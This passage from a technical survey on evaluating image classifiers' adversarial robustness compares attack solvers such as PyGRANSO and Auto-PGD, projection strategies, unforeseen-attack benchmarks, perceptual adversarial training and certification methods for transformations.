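Auto-PGD stops after a set number of iterations, whether or not it has converged. PyGRANSO stops when the total constraint violation and a measure of stationarity are both small. The usual test for stationarity, a gradient close to zero, fails at a kink. For example, |x| has its minimum at 0, but its slope is −1 on one side and 1 on the other, however close x is to 0. PyGRANSO therefore looks for a weighted average of recent gradients that is close to zero, such as the equal-weight average of −1 and 1.

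Liang and colleagues set both tolerances to 0.01. If a run reaches its iteration limit before meeting them, the evaluator can see that it needs more time. However, the violation tolerance is large enough that an image with one colour value changed by 0.04 could pass under an ℓ∞ limit of 0.03. An evaluator who wants strictly feasible images needs a tighter tolerance or a final correction, followed by another check of the label.

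Passing both tests also doesn't guarantee a global maximum. A stationary point can be a poor local maximum, and the solver cannot detect this. To reduce the risk, Liang and colleagues run the solver briefly from ten random starts and continue only the most promising run.

#### Results on ℓp balls

The table compares the robust accuracy of defended networks under the solver and Auto-PGD, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks. The last column counts an image as broken if either method broke it with either loss.

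| Data and budget | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, margin | PyGRANSO, cross-entropy | PyGRANSO, margin | All combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1, 12 | 0.97% | 0.00% | 17.93% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 81.81% | 81.06% | 81.99% | 81.02% | 80.77% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 0.03 | 69.44% | 67.71% | 88.71% | 68.20% | 67.26% |
| ImageNet-100, ℓ2, 4.7 | 42.44% | 44.06% | 42.50% | 43.52% | 40.46% |
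| ImageNet-100, ℓ∞, 0.016 | 46.78% | 47.54% | 73.92% | 47.72% | 45.12% |

With the margin loss, the solver came within about half a percentage point of Auto-PGD or did slightly better. With cross-entropy, it was nearly useless in ℓ∞ balls. It lowered the ImageNet-100 network's accuracy only from 75.04% on unaltered images to 73.92%. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the steep gradient of cross-entropy, as they did for LPIPS balls.

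They also argue that PyGRANSO and Auto-PGD complement each other. The combined scores support this, but the gain is small. In ℓ2, adding PyGRANSO to Auto-PGD with both losses lowered the score from 80.92% to 80.77% on CIFAR-10 and from 40.86% to 40.46% on ImageNet-100.

The solver's settings matter too. *Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond ℓp Metrics* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2022) used an earlier version that clipped pixel values directly and capped cross-entropy at 10. On the same CIFAR-10 network in ℓ∞, it left accuracy at 72.8% with the margin loss and 73.6% with cross-entropy. The later version was stronger with the margin loss but much weaker with cross-entropy.

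Liang and colleagues compared PyGRANSO with FAB, AutoAttack's minimum-distance attack, on the min-radius form. On 88 CIFAR-10 images, the median ℓ1 radius was 7.29 with PyGRANSO and 10.50 with FAB. The two methods were about equal in ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

#### The ℓ1.5 and ℓ8 tests

Liang and colleagues had no established attack to compare with in ℓ1.5 and ℓ8, so they checked whether the solver's own estimates of the robustness radii of 60 CIFAR-10 images were consistent. An ℓp norm never rises as p increases, so each image's ℓ1.5 radius should be at least its ℓ2 radius, which should be at least its ℓ8 radius. This held for all the images. But quite large errors could leave the order intact, because a change of equal size at all 3,072 values is about four times as long in ℓ1.5 as in ℓ2 and about twenty times as long in ℓ2 as in ℓ8.

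In their other, more informative check, they ran the max-loss form on each image with budgets of 0.8 and 1.2 times its estimated radius. If the radii were exact and the search perfect, robust accuracy would be 100% at the smaller budget and 0% at the larger.

| Norm | Robust accuracy at 0.8 × radius | Robust accuracy at 1.2 × radius |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1.5 | 98.33% | 13% |
| ℓ8 | 93.33% | 1% |

In ℓ8, the solver fooled the network on four of the 60 images with 80% of the supposedly smallest change, so the first search had overestimated those radii. In ℓ1.5, it failed on about eight images at 120% of the radius where it had already found an adversarial example. The solver works on these norms, but it makes errors both when searching for the smallest change and when attacking at a fixed radius. An evaluator can run the same test on any distance, even when no other attack exists for comparison.

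PyGRANSO took about ten times as long as Auto-PGD on the max-loss form, even though Auto-PGD ran five times per image. On the min-radius form, PyGRANSO was faster than FAB except for ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10. Liang and colleagues recommend PyGRANSO for evaluation, where accuracy matters more than speed, but not for adversarial training.

### One projection at the end

Deng and colleagues let the search leave the set freely and project only the final answer. Their method combines a penalty with a proximal term, which discourages the search from moving far in one round. Restated for an attack, each round starts from x and looks for the z that maximises

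loss(z) − λ·max(0, c(z)) − (β/2)‖z − x‖².

If β is large enough, the last term outweighs the upward curvature of the others, so each round's objective has a single peak that simple gradient steps can approach. The steps stay inside a large ball, which is easy to project onto. After the last round, the method picks one of the results at random and projects it onto the actual constraint set.

The output is exactly feasible and, with probability at least two thirds, close to a nearly stationary point of the original problem. For a non-convex set, this closeness requires λ to exceed a threshold set by the steepness of the loss and the constraint. It also requires the slope conditions, which trained networks are not known to meet. The theory further assumes a projection oracle, a procedure that returns an exact nearest point. An LPIPS ball has no such procedure, so the method would reduce the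 number of projections to one but provide no way to compute it.

In one set of machine-learning tests, projecting once gave similar errors to projecting after every update and took much less time. On one rainfall-prediction task, the average time fell from 659 to 15 seconds. The two methods used different numbers of updates, which may explain part of the time difference.

Deng and colleagues did not test adversarial attacks, where projecting late adds the risk that the projected image is close to a stationary point but the model can still classify it correctly. Similarly, most FMN attacks failed once Shirian and colleagues had trimmed the finished changes. An attack could reduce this risk by projecting the results of several rounds and testing each one, which would require a few more projections.

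### Learned projections

Chzhen and Donti train the encoder and decoder of their learned projection in two phases. In the first, the two networks learn to reconstruct feasible points. In the second, the encoder learns to map feasible points inside a ball and infeasible points outside it. A third network learns to distinguish feasible from infeasible points, and its output trains the decoder to map every point in the ball to a feasible point.

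On the two crescents, the second phase raised the share of problems for which the single-decoder version gave feasible answers from 64%–83% to 84%–97%. Without the loss that separates the inside of the ball from the outside, that share was 19%–28%. A trained model took about half a millisecond per problem, compared with 48 to 79 milliseconds for the PGD baseline.

The learned projection is this fast only after training on many feasible and infeasible points, and Chzhen and Donti found the training somewhat unstable. Their optimisation tests had at most ten variables. In a simulated navigation task, where the allowed actions depended on the robot's surroundings, the learned projection reduced average violations from 167 to 24 per 1,000 steps, which still left many unsafe actions. In an image attack, S(x) would similarly change with each image, and there would be thousands of variables.

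Applying the learned projection after every step can also cancel an attack's progress, as the entropy-based projection did on Wasserstein balls. An autoencoder reproduces its input only approximately, so it can move a point that was already feasible. This can cancel the attack's progress if the movement is larger than the gradient step.

### What each method needs

In the table, "feasible" means that the output satisfies the method's constraint. In the min-radius form, that constraint is that the label be wrong.

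| Method | Needs a projection? | Needs a convex set? | Gradients it uses | Output always feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | At every step | Only for its stronger guarantees | Loss | Yes, if the projection is exact |
| Penalty | No | No | Loss and constraint | No |
| Augmented Lagrangian | No | No | Loss and constraint | No |
| Barrier | No, but it needs a feasible start | No | Loss and constraint | Yes, if it checks every step exactly |
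| Frank–Wolfe | No, it solves a linear problem | Yes | Loss | Yes, on a convex set |
| PyGRANSO with folding | No | No | Loss and constraint | No, only within a tolerance |
| One final projection | Once | No, but it needs slope conditions | Loss and constraint | Yes, if the projection is exact |
| Learned projection | A trained substitute | No | Loss, plus examples of the set for training | No |

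## How far scores for different sets can be trusted and compared

Even a perfect search measures robustness to only one perturbation set, and a real attacker may prefer another. A score on one set guarantees something about a second set only if the first contains the second. Neither of the CIFAR-10 reference sets, the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 and the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255, contains the other, so a network could do well on one and badly on the other. Because an image has 3,072 colour values, the ℓ2 ball contains ℓ∞ balls only up to a radius of 0.5/√3,072, or about 2.3/255. The ℓ∞ ball contains ℓ2 balls only up to a radius of 8/255, or about 0.031.

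*Position* (2024) points out that little theory predicts which other attacks a defence will withstand, except when one perturbation set contains another. One argument is that a network whose output changes slowly as its input changes should resist many kinds of perturbation. In practice, stronger regularisation to slow these output changes improves robustness to unforeseen attacks but lowers clean accuracy. Most of what researchers know about transfer therefore comes from experiments.

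### The unforeseen-robustness score

In 2019, Kang and colleagues trained 48 networks on ImageNet-100, most of them against a single attack, and tested them against eight. To summarise the results, they built a score from six attacks that a defender is not supposed to train on: ℓ1, elastic, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor. Each attack has six budgets. At each budget, the reference accuracy is the best that adversarial training against that same attack achieved. A network's score for one attack is

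100 × (sum of its six accuracies) / (sum of the six reference accuracies).

Suppose a network's accuracies at the six budgets are 80, 70, 50, 30, 10 and 0%, and the reference accuracies are 80, 75, 70, 60, 45 and 30%. The sums are 240 and 360, so the score is 100 × 240/360, or about 67. The overall score is the average over the six attacks. The table lists budgets on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, and its ℓ∞ column gives the score, calculated the same way, for the ℓ∞ attack alone.

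| Trained against | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ score | Unforeseen score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, budget 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, budget 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| ℓ∞, budget 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, budget 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, budget 1,200 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 46.8 |
| ℓ2, budget 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Some robustness clearly carries over, since every defended network scored at least twice as high as the undefended one. But raising the ℓ∞ training budget from 4 to 32 lowered the unforeseen score from 42.3 to 31.8 while raising the ℓ∞ score from 72.1 to 88.1, so a test using only ℓ∞ attacks would have shown an improvement. Part of the drop in the unforeseen score may come from lower clean accuracy, which the score does not correct for. Lower clean accuracy cannot explain the advantage of ℓ2 training, because the network with an ℓ2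 budget of 2,400 had higher clean accuracy than the one with an ℓ∞ budget of 16 and scored 13 points higher.

Training against ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks together took twice the computation and raised the best score only from 50.7 to 50.9. The absolute scores are probably too high for every network, because each attack had to produce one randomly chosen wrong label, which is harder than producing any wrong label.

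### What the 2023 revision changed

Kang and colleagues revised the benchmark in 2023. It now has 19 attacks, 18 of them new, and covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The new, simpler score is the average accuracy under eight core attacks, each at one medium budget. The core attacks include "wood", which overlays rings like those in timber, and "glitch", which greys the image and shifts its colour channels in horizontal bars. All of them run PGD on the parameters of a transformation.

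| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD, ℓ∞ 4/255 | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, trained against ℓ∞ 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, trained against ℓ2 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| Vision transformer, trained against ℓ∞ 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| DINOv2, no adversarial training | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

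ℓ2 training still scores higher than ℓ∞ training on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, that advantage disappeared when the networks trained on a much larger set of generated images, with ℓ2 training scoring 51.2% and ℓ∞ training 51.5%. We can't tell from the revision whether scores decline at large ℓ∞ budgets, because it reports a rise from 6.4% to 10.0% as the training budget went from 2/255 to 8/255, and the decline in 2019 began only above 8/255.

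DINOv2, a large network pretrained without labels, came first, but its ranking is doubtful. When Kang and colleagues replaced ordinary PGD with the two Auto-PGD attacks from AutoAttack, DINOv2's ℓ∞ accuracy fell from 15.3% to 0%, while that of the ResNet-50 trained against ℓ∞ changes fell only from 38.9% to 33.8%. The core attacks also rely on PGD, and nobody reran them with a stronger search, so they may have missed many of DINOv2's failures too.

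An average over attacks also doesn't show the worst result. ConvNeXt-V2-large scored 19.2% overall but 0% under the JPEG attack, so an attacker who could choose among the eight attacks would fool it on every image. DINOv2's lowest score was 14.2%, under the snow attack. Its accuracy against the same attacker would be at most 14.2%, and lower if another attack fools it on images where the snow attack fails.

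### Training against a perceptual distance

Perceptual adversarial training is meant to make a network robust to many kinds of image change at once by training it on the images that a fast LPIPS attack finds. Laidlaw and colleagues tested it on ImageNet-100 with five attacks not used in training. The last column shows union accuracy, the share of images that a network labels correctly under all five attacks.

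| Trained against | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | JPEG | Warping | Recolouring | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% |
| ℓ2 | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% |
| LPIPS | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% |

Perceptual training did slightly worse than ℓ2 training on the first three attacks but much better on warping and recolouring, which accounts for its lead in the last column. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute the result to the distance measures. Warped, recoloured and noisy images that people find about equally altered lie at similar LPIPS distances from their originals but at very different ℓp distances, and an ℓp ball large enough to contain them all would make training fail. Clean accuracy was lower with perceptual training (72.6%) than with ℓ2 (75.3%) or ℓ∞ training (81.7%).

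On CIFAR-10, perceptual training also achieved higher union accuracy than training on the other attacks directly. The best direct method, which trained on whichever attack raised the loss most, reached 21.4%. Perceptual training reached 27.8% in a quarter of the time, but its clean accuracy was lower, at 71.6% compared with 84.0%.

Perceptual training had a smaller lead over ℓ2 training on attacks that the perceptual researchers had not selected. On a 100-class version of the 2023 benchmark, perceptual training scored 26.2% and the best ℓ2 network scored 25.0%. The main text of the revision gives 22.6% for the ℓ2 baseline, so the gap is between one and four points. Adding a penalty on variation in the network's later layers raised the perceptual score to 29.5%.

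Liang, Liang and colleagues dispute the claim of generality more directly in *Implications of Solution Patterns on Adversarial Robustness*. Both the ℓ2 network and the perceptual network had 0% accuracy under an ℓ1 attack with a budget of 1,200. That budget is 30 times the ImageNet reference value of 40 that Scionis and colleagues use, so the result is weak evidence about small sparse changes. Liang and colleagues also argue from sparsity, which they measure by dividing the ℓ1 norm of a change by its ℓ2 norm. The ratio is 1 when a single value changes and √n when all n values change equally. Attacks within LPIPS balls gave ratios similar to those of ℓ2 attacks, so the two kinds of training may expose a network to similar changes. But the ratio ignores where the changes fall. A warp and random noise can have the same ratio, and the perceptual network withstood warps more than twice as often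 as the ℓ2 network.

The perceptual network still has only 2.4% accuracy under the LPIPS attack. Training spread its robustness over more kinds of change but did not make it robust to the whole set the training was meant to cover.

### Agreement with people outside the ball

Another test of transfer is whether robust networks classify unfamiliar images the way people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) studied four ImageNet networks trained against ℓ∞ changes of 4/255. For each pair of networks, they searched a GAN's inputs for images that the two networks confidently placed in different classes. Sixty people then chose between the two classes for 1,008 of these images, with ten people judging each.

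On images made to target it, each of the four networks agreed with a person's choice 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The majority choice of the other participants predicted the same choices with 85.0% to 86.8% accuracy. The networks' average had to be about 50%, because each image had two opposing networks and two possible answers, so every human answer agreed with exactly one network. One network could still have done much better than the others. In a simulation, a network that shared people's category boundaries agreed with them about 86% of the time, far more often than any of the four did.

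The results for 17 other robust networks are easier to interpret, because the search had not targeted them. These networks agreed with individual participants on 67.3% of judgements, while participants agreed with each other on 81.3%. The images are still a hard sample, because two robust networks had disagreed on every one. Among the 17, networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree better with participants, but with so few networks, only a strong relation could be detected.

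This finding is consistent with the networks' ℓ∞ scores. Reznik and colleagues note that adversarial training directly constrains a network only near natural photographs, and their generated images were not confined to any norm ball. But the finding gives reason to doubt that a better ℓ∞ score alone will bring a network's categories closer to human ones.

### Making budgets comparable

A network with 51% accuracy under warping and 38% under ℓ2 changes is not necessarily better at handling warps, because the warps may have been milder. Comparing the two scores requires a common measure of perturbation size.

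One option is to match budgets by how visible the changes are to people. In their study of how often people notice altered images, Laidlaw and colleagues chose small, medium and large budgets for each attack so that, at each level, people noticed the changes from different attacks about equally often. The ImageNet-100 results above use the medium budgets. Their CIFAR-10 results are not matched in this way, because two of the attacks kept the budgets from their original papers. Matching by visibility also depends on the attack used to produce the images, since a stronger attack within the same set may find more visible changes, as happened with LPIPS.

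To check that labels are still valid after an attack, evaluators should ask people what an image shows, not whether it has changed. Kang and colleagues did this for the 2023 benchmark, taking the majority vote of four raters per image. People labelled 95.4% of unaltered images and 91.2% of attacked images correctly. For glitch, they labelled only 80.2% correctly and judged 16.0% corrupted or ambiguous. "Medium" glitch is therefore harder for people than medium JPEG, where they labelled 93.4% correctly. Evaluators could lower the glitch budget until people did equally well on both.

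The 2019 benchmark matched budgets by attack strength instead. For each attack, Kang and colleagues started with a budget that barely lowered the accuracy of a network trained against that attack, then repeatedly doubled the budget up to the largest distortions in the benchmark. From these candidates, they picked the six whose reference accuracies were closest to those for ℓ∞. This method requires no human study beyond a check on the largest budgets, and it works even for attacks that are not measured by the same distance.

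The procedure's weakness is that it calibrates a particular implementation of the attack, not the set of allowed changes. If a search for bad warps often gets stuck, trained networks will look strong against warping, and the procedure will choose larger warps as a result. A better search would then require new budgets, even though the allowed images had not changed. The reference accuracies also come from one network design, so a better design could score above 100.

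Reporting a curve of accuracy against ε avoids choosing a single budget. Scionis and colleagues compare two CIFAR-10 networks, one trained against three norm balls together and one against ℓ∞ alone. The networks' ℓ2 curves cross at a budget larger than the reference budget, so which network ranks higher depends on the budget. Robustness radii for individual images also identify the images on which a network is most fragile.

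Curves and radii can be compared directly only when they use the same distance measure. An ℓ2 radius of 0.8 and an LPIPS radius of 0.1 are in different units, and rescaling either axis changes the area under its curve. Union accuracy is often more useful for comparisons across sets because it requires no conversion between budgets, provided each budget is acceptable on its own terms. It also reflects how much the attacks overlap, which separate scores do not. If two attacks each break 40% of all images, accuracy against both can range from 20%, if they break different images, to 60%, if they break the same ones.

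### Telling a robust network from a weak attack

A high score can mean that the network is robust or that the search failed. The simplest check is to publish three counts: feasible successes, feasible failures and infeasible outputs. An infeasible output counts as a failed search, whatever label the network gives it. The evaluator should measure each final image after clipping and rounding, using code separate from the attack's. In the LPIPS test, this check showed that 56.8% of the fast variant's images were feasible successes and 41.6% were outside the ball.

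Some results can occur only when the search has failed. True robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows, so rises in measured accuracy exposed the failures on Wasserstein balls and loan records. True robust accuracy should also fall to almost nothing at very large budgets. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attack can turn any image into a uniform mid-grey. The network gives that grey image only one label, so its robust accuracy on a balanced ten-class test set can be at most 10%, and a higher score proves that the attack has failed.

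Accuracy that barely falls as the perturbation budget grows can also mean that the attack is failing. Under PGD, DINOv2's ImageNet accuracy was 16.7% at 2/255, 15.3% at 4/255 and 14.4% at 8/255. Such a small drop over a fourfold increase in budget would be strange for a network with real but limited robustness. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy reduced accuracy to 1% or less at all three budgets.

Running more steps and restarts tests whether a search has finished. If accuracy is still falling when the number of steps doubles, the published figure is too high. If accuracy has stopped falling, the figure may still be too high, because every run may miss the same adversarial examples. Stable results across random seeds don't rule this out, since a search that always gets stuck would also give stable results. Kang and colleagues found that the 2023 score had a standard deviation of at most 0.1 points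 over five seeds.

Attacks that work differently are more likely to miss different adversarial examples. Liang and colleagues found that the general solver PyGRANSO produced changes with a wider range of sparsity than Auto-PGD did, and that the choice of loss also affected the pattern. They conclude that an evaluation should cover as many patterns as possible, and that exact robust accuracy may be unattainable if there are infinitely many. But measuring robust accuracy doesn't require that much coverage, because one feasible adversarial example is enough to count an image as broken. A new pattern lowers the score only if it breaks an image that earlier attacks missed.

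#### What attack benchmarks have found

The same attack can be strong or weak depending on how it is implemented. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes AttackBench, which tested 102 attacks on nine networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. AttackBench gives every attack the same number of forward and backward passes and keeps the smallest successful change found during the run, whereas many software libraries return only the last one.

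AttackBench measures optimality, which compares an attack with the best result that any attack in the pool achieved on each image. Let a be the network's clean accuracy and E the budget at which the combined attacks reduce accuracy to zero. Let A be the area under this attack's accuracy curve up to E, and B the area under the combined curve. Then

optimality = (aE − A) / (aE − B).

With a = 0.9, E = 1, A = 0.45 and B = 0.30, optimality is 0.45/0.60, or 75%.

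On CIFAR-10, the AdvLib library's version of Auto-PGD had an optimality of 90.9%, and the ART library's version had 26%. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. Other implementations crashed or mishandled class labels. Readers therefore can't judge a score if the evaluator only says that they used Auto-PGD.

Scionis and colleagues used the same measure to assemble groups of attacks. Their procedure starts with an empty group and repeatedly adds passes for whichever attack improves average optimality most per added pass, up to a total of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 per image. They built the groups on 17 defended networks and tested them on 13 others.

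The resulting mixtures depend on the norm. In ℓ∞, about 63% of the 12,000 passes went to versions of Auto-PGD. In ℓ2, only 24% did, while half went to a primal-dual method and a quarter to the augmented Lagrangian attack of Rony and colleagues. Projection-based attacks are thus still among the strongest on the ℓ∞ ball, where projection is simplest, but other methods seem to do better on the ℓ2 ball, even though it also has an exact projection.

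With 12,000 passes, the groups matched or exceeded AutoAttack's optimality on all 13 test networks in ℓ1, on 12 in ℓ2 and on 10 in ℓ∞. The largest improvement in ℓ2, on an ImageNet network, was from 93.7% to 98.4%. In ℓ∞, every improvement was below one percentage point, so AutoAttack remains a good test there.

The comparison slightly favours the new groups, because they were drawn from the same pool that defines 100% optimality and because Scionis and colleagues had to estimate AutoAttack's curve from ten budgets. A more fundamental limit is that optimality is relative to known attacks. If all of them miss the same adversarial examples, the best attack still scores 100%.

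#### Where exhaustive search helps

A grid search does not depend on gradients, and for rotations and shifts it found failures that PGD had missed. When there are many parameters, gradient attacks find failures that random search misses. On the 2023 benchmark, accuracy was 74.1% under a random search with 1,000 forward passes per image and 7.2% under the gradient attacks. An evaluator can still use a grid as a spot check by fixing all but two or three parameters, searching the rest exhaustively, and seeing whether the gradient attack does as well on the same small problem.

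### Certified bounds for transformations

A certificate shows how much uncertainty remains after an attack. If attacks leave 40% accuracy and a certificate covers 35% of images, the true robust accuracy is between 35% and 40%.

For a transformation with few parameters, such as rotation, checking a grid of values can certify robustness over the whole range if one can prove a limit on how fast the network's scores change. Suppose the correct class leads every other class by at least 2 at each angle on a grid with 2° spacing. Every angle in the range is within 1° of a grid point, so if the lead provably changes by at most 1.5 per degree, it never drops below 0.5 and the network classifies the image correctly throughout. Proving a useful limit is difficult because known bounds on a deep network's rate of change are often far above the real rate. With a bound of 15 per degree, the grid would have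 to be about eight times finer.

Another method divides the parameter range into short intervals, finds the lowest and highest value each pixel can take in each interval, and carries these ranges through the network layer by layer. Suppose a shift of θ pixels, with θ between 0 and 0.5, gives two neighbouring pixels the values 0.2 + 0.6θ and 0.8 − 0.6θ. Let the classifier's margin be their sum minus 0.9. The true margin is always 0.1, because one pixel gains what the other loses. Treated separately, the pixels could be as low as 0.2 and 0.5, which gives a margin of −0.2 and so doesn't rule out a change of label. With four intervals of length 0.125, each pixel varies by only 0.075 within an interval. The lowest possible margin is then 0.025, so the label is safe. Shorter intervals give tighter bounds but more cases to check. With three parameters, halving every interval multiplies the number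 of cases by eight.

Random smoothing runs the network on many randomly transformed copies of an image and returns the most common answer, so certification can avoid analysing the network's layers. If the random rotation angles have a standard deviation of 10°, and the top two answers have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the formula for latent codes also applies and certifies rotations of up to 12.8°. The formula assumes that rotating by 5° and then by 10° is the same as rotating by 15°. This is only approximately true on a pixel grid, because each rotation interpolates and slightly blurs the image, and may push corners out of the frame. A valid certificate must bound the error from interpolation and cropping and subtract its effect. Estimating the probabilities from a finite sample also adds a small chance that the certificate is wrong. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not to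 the network inside it.
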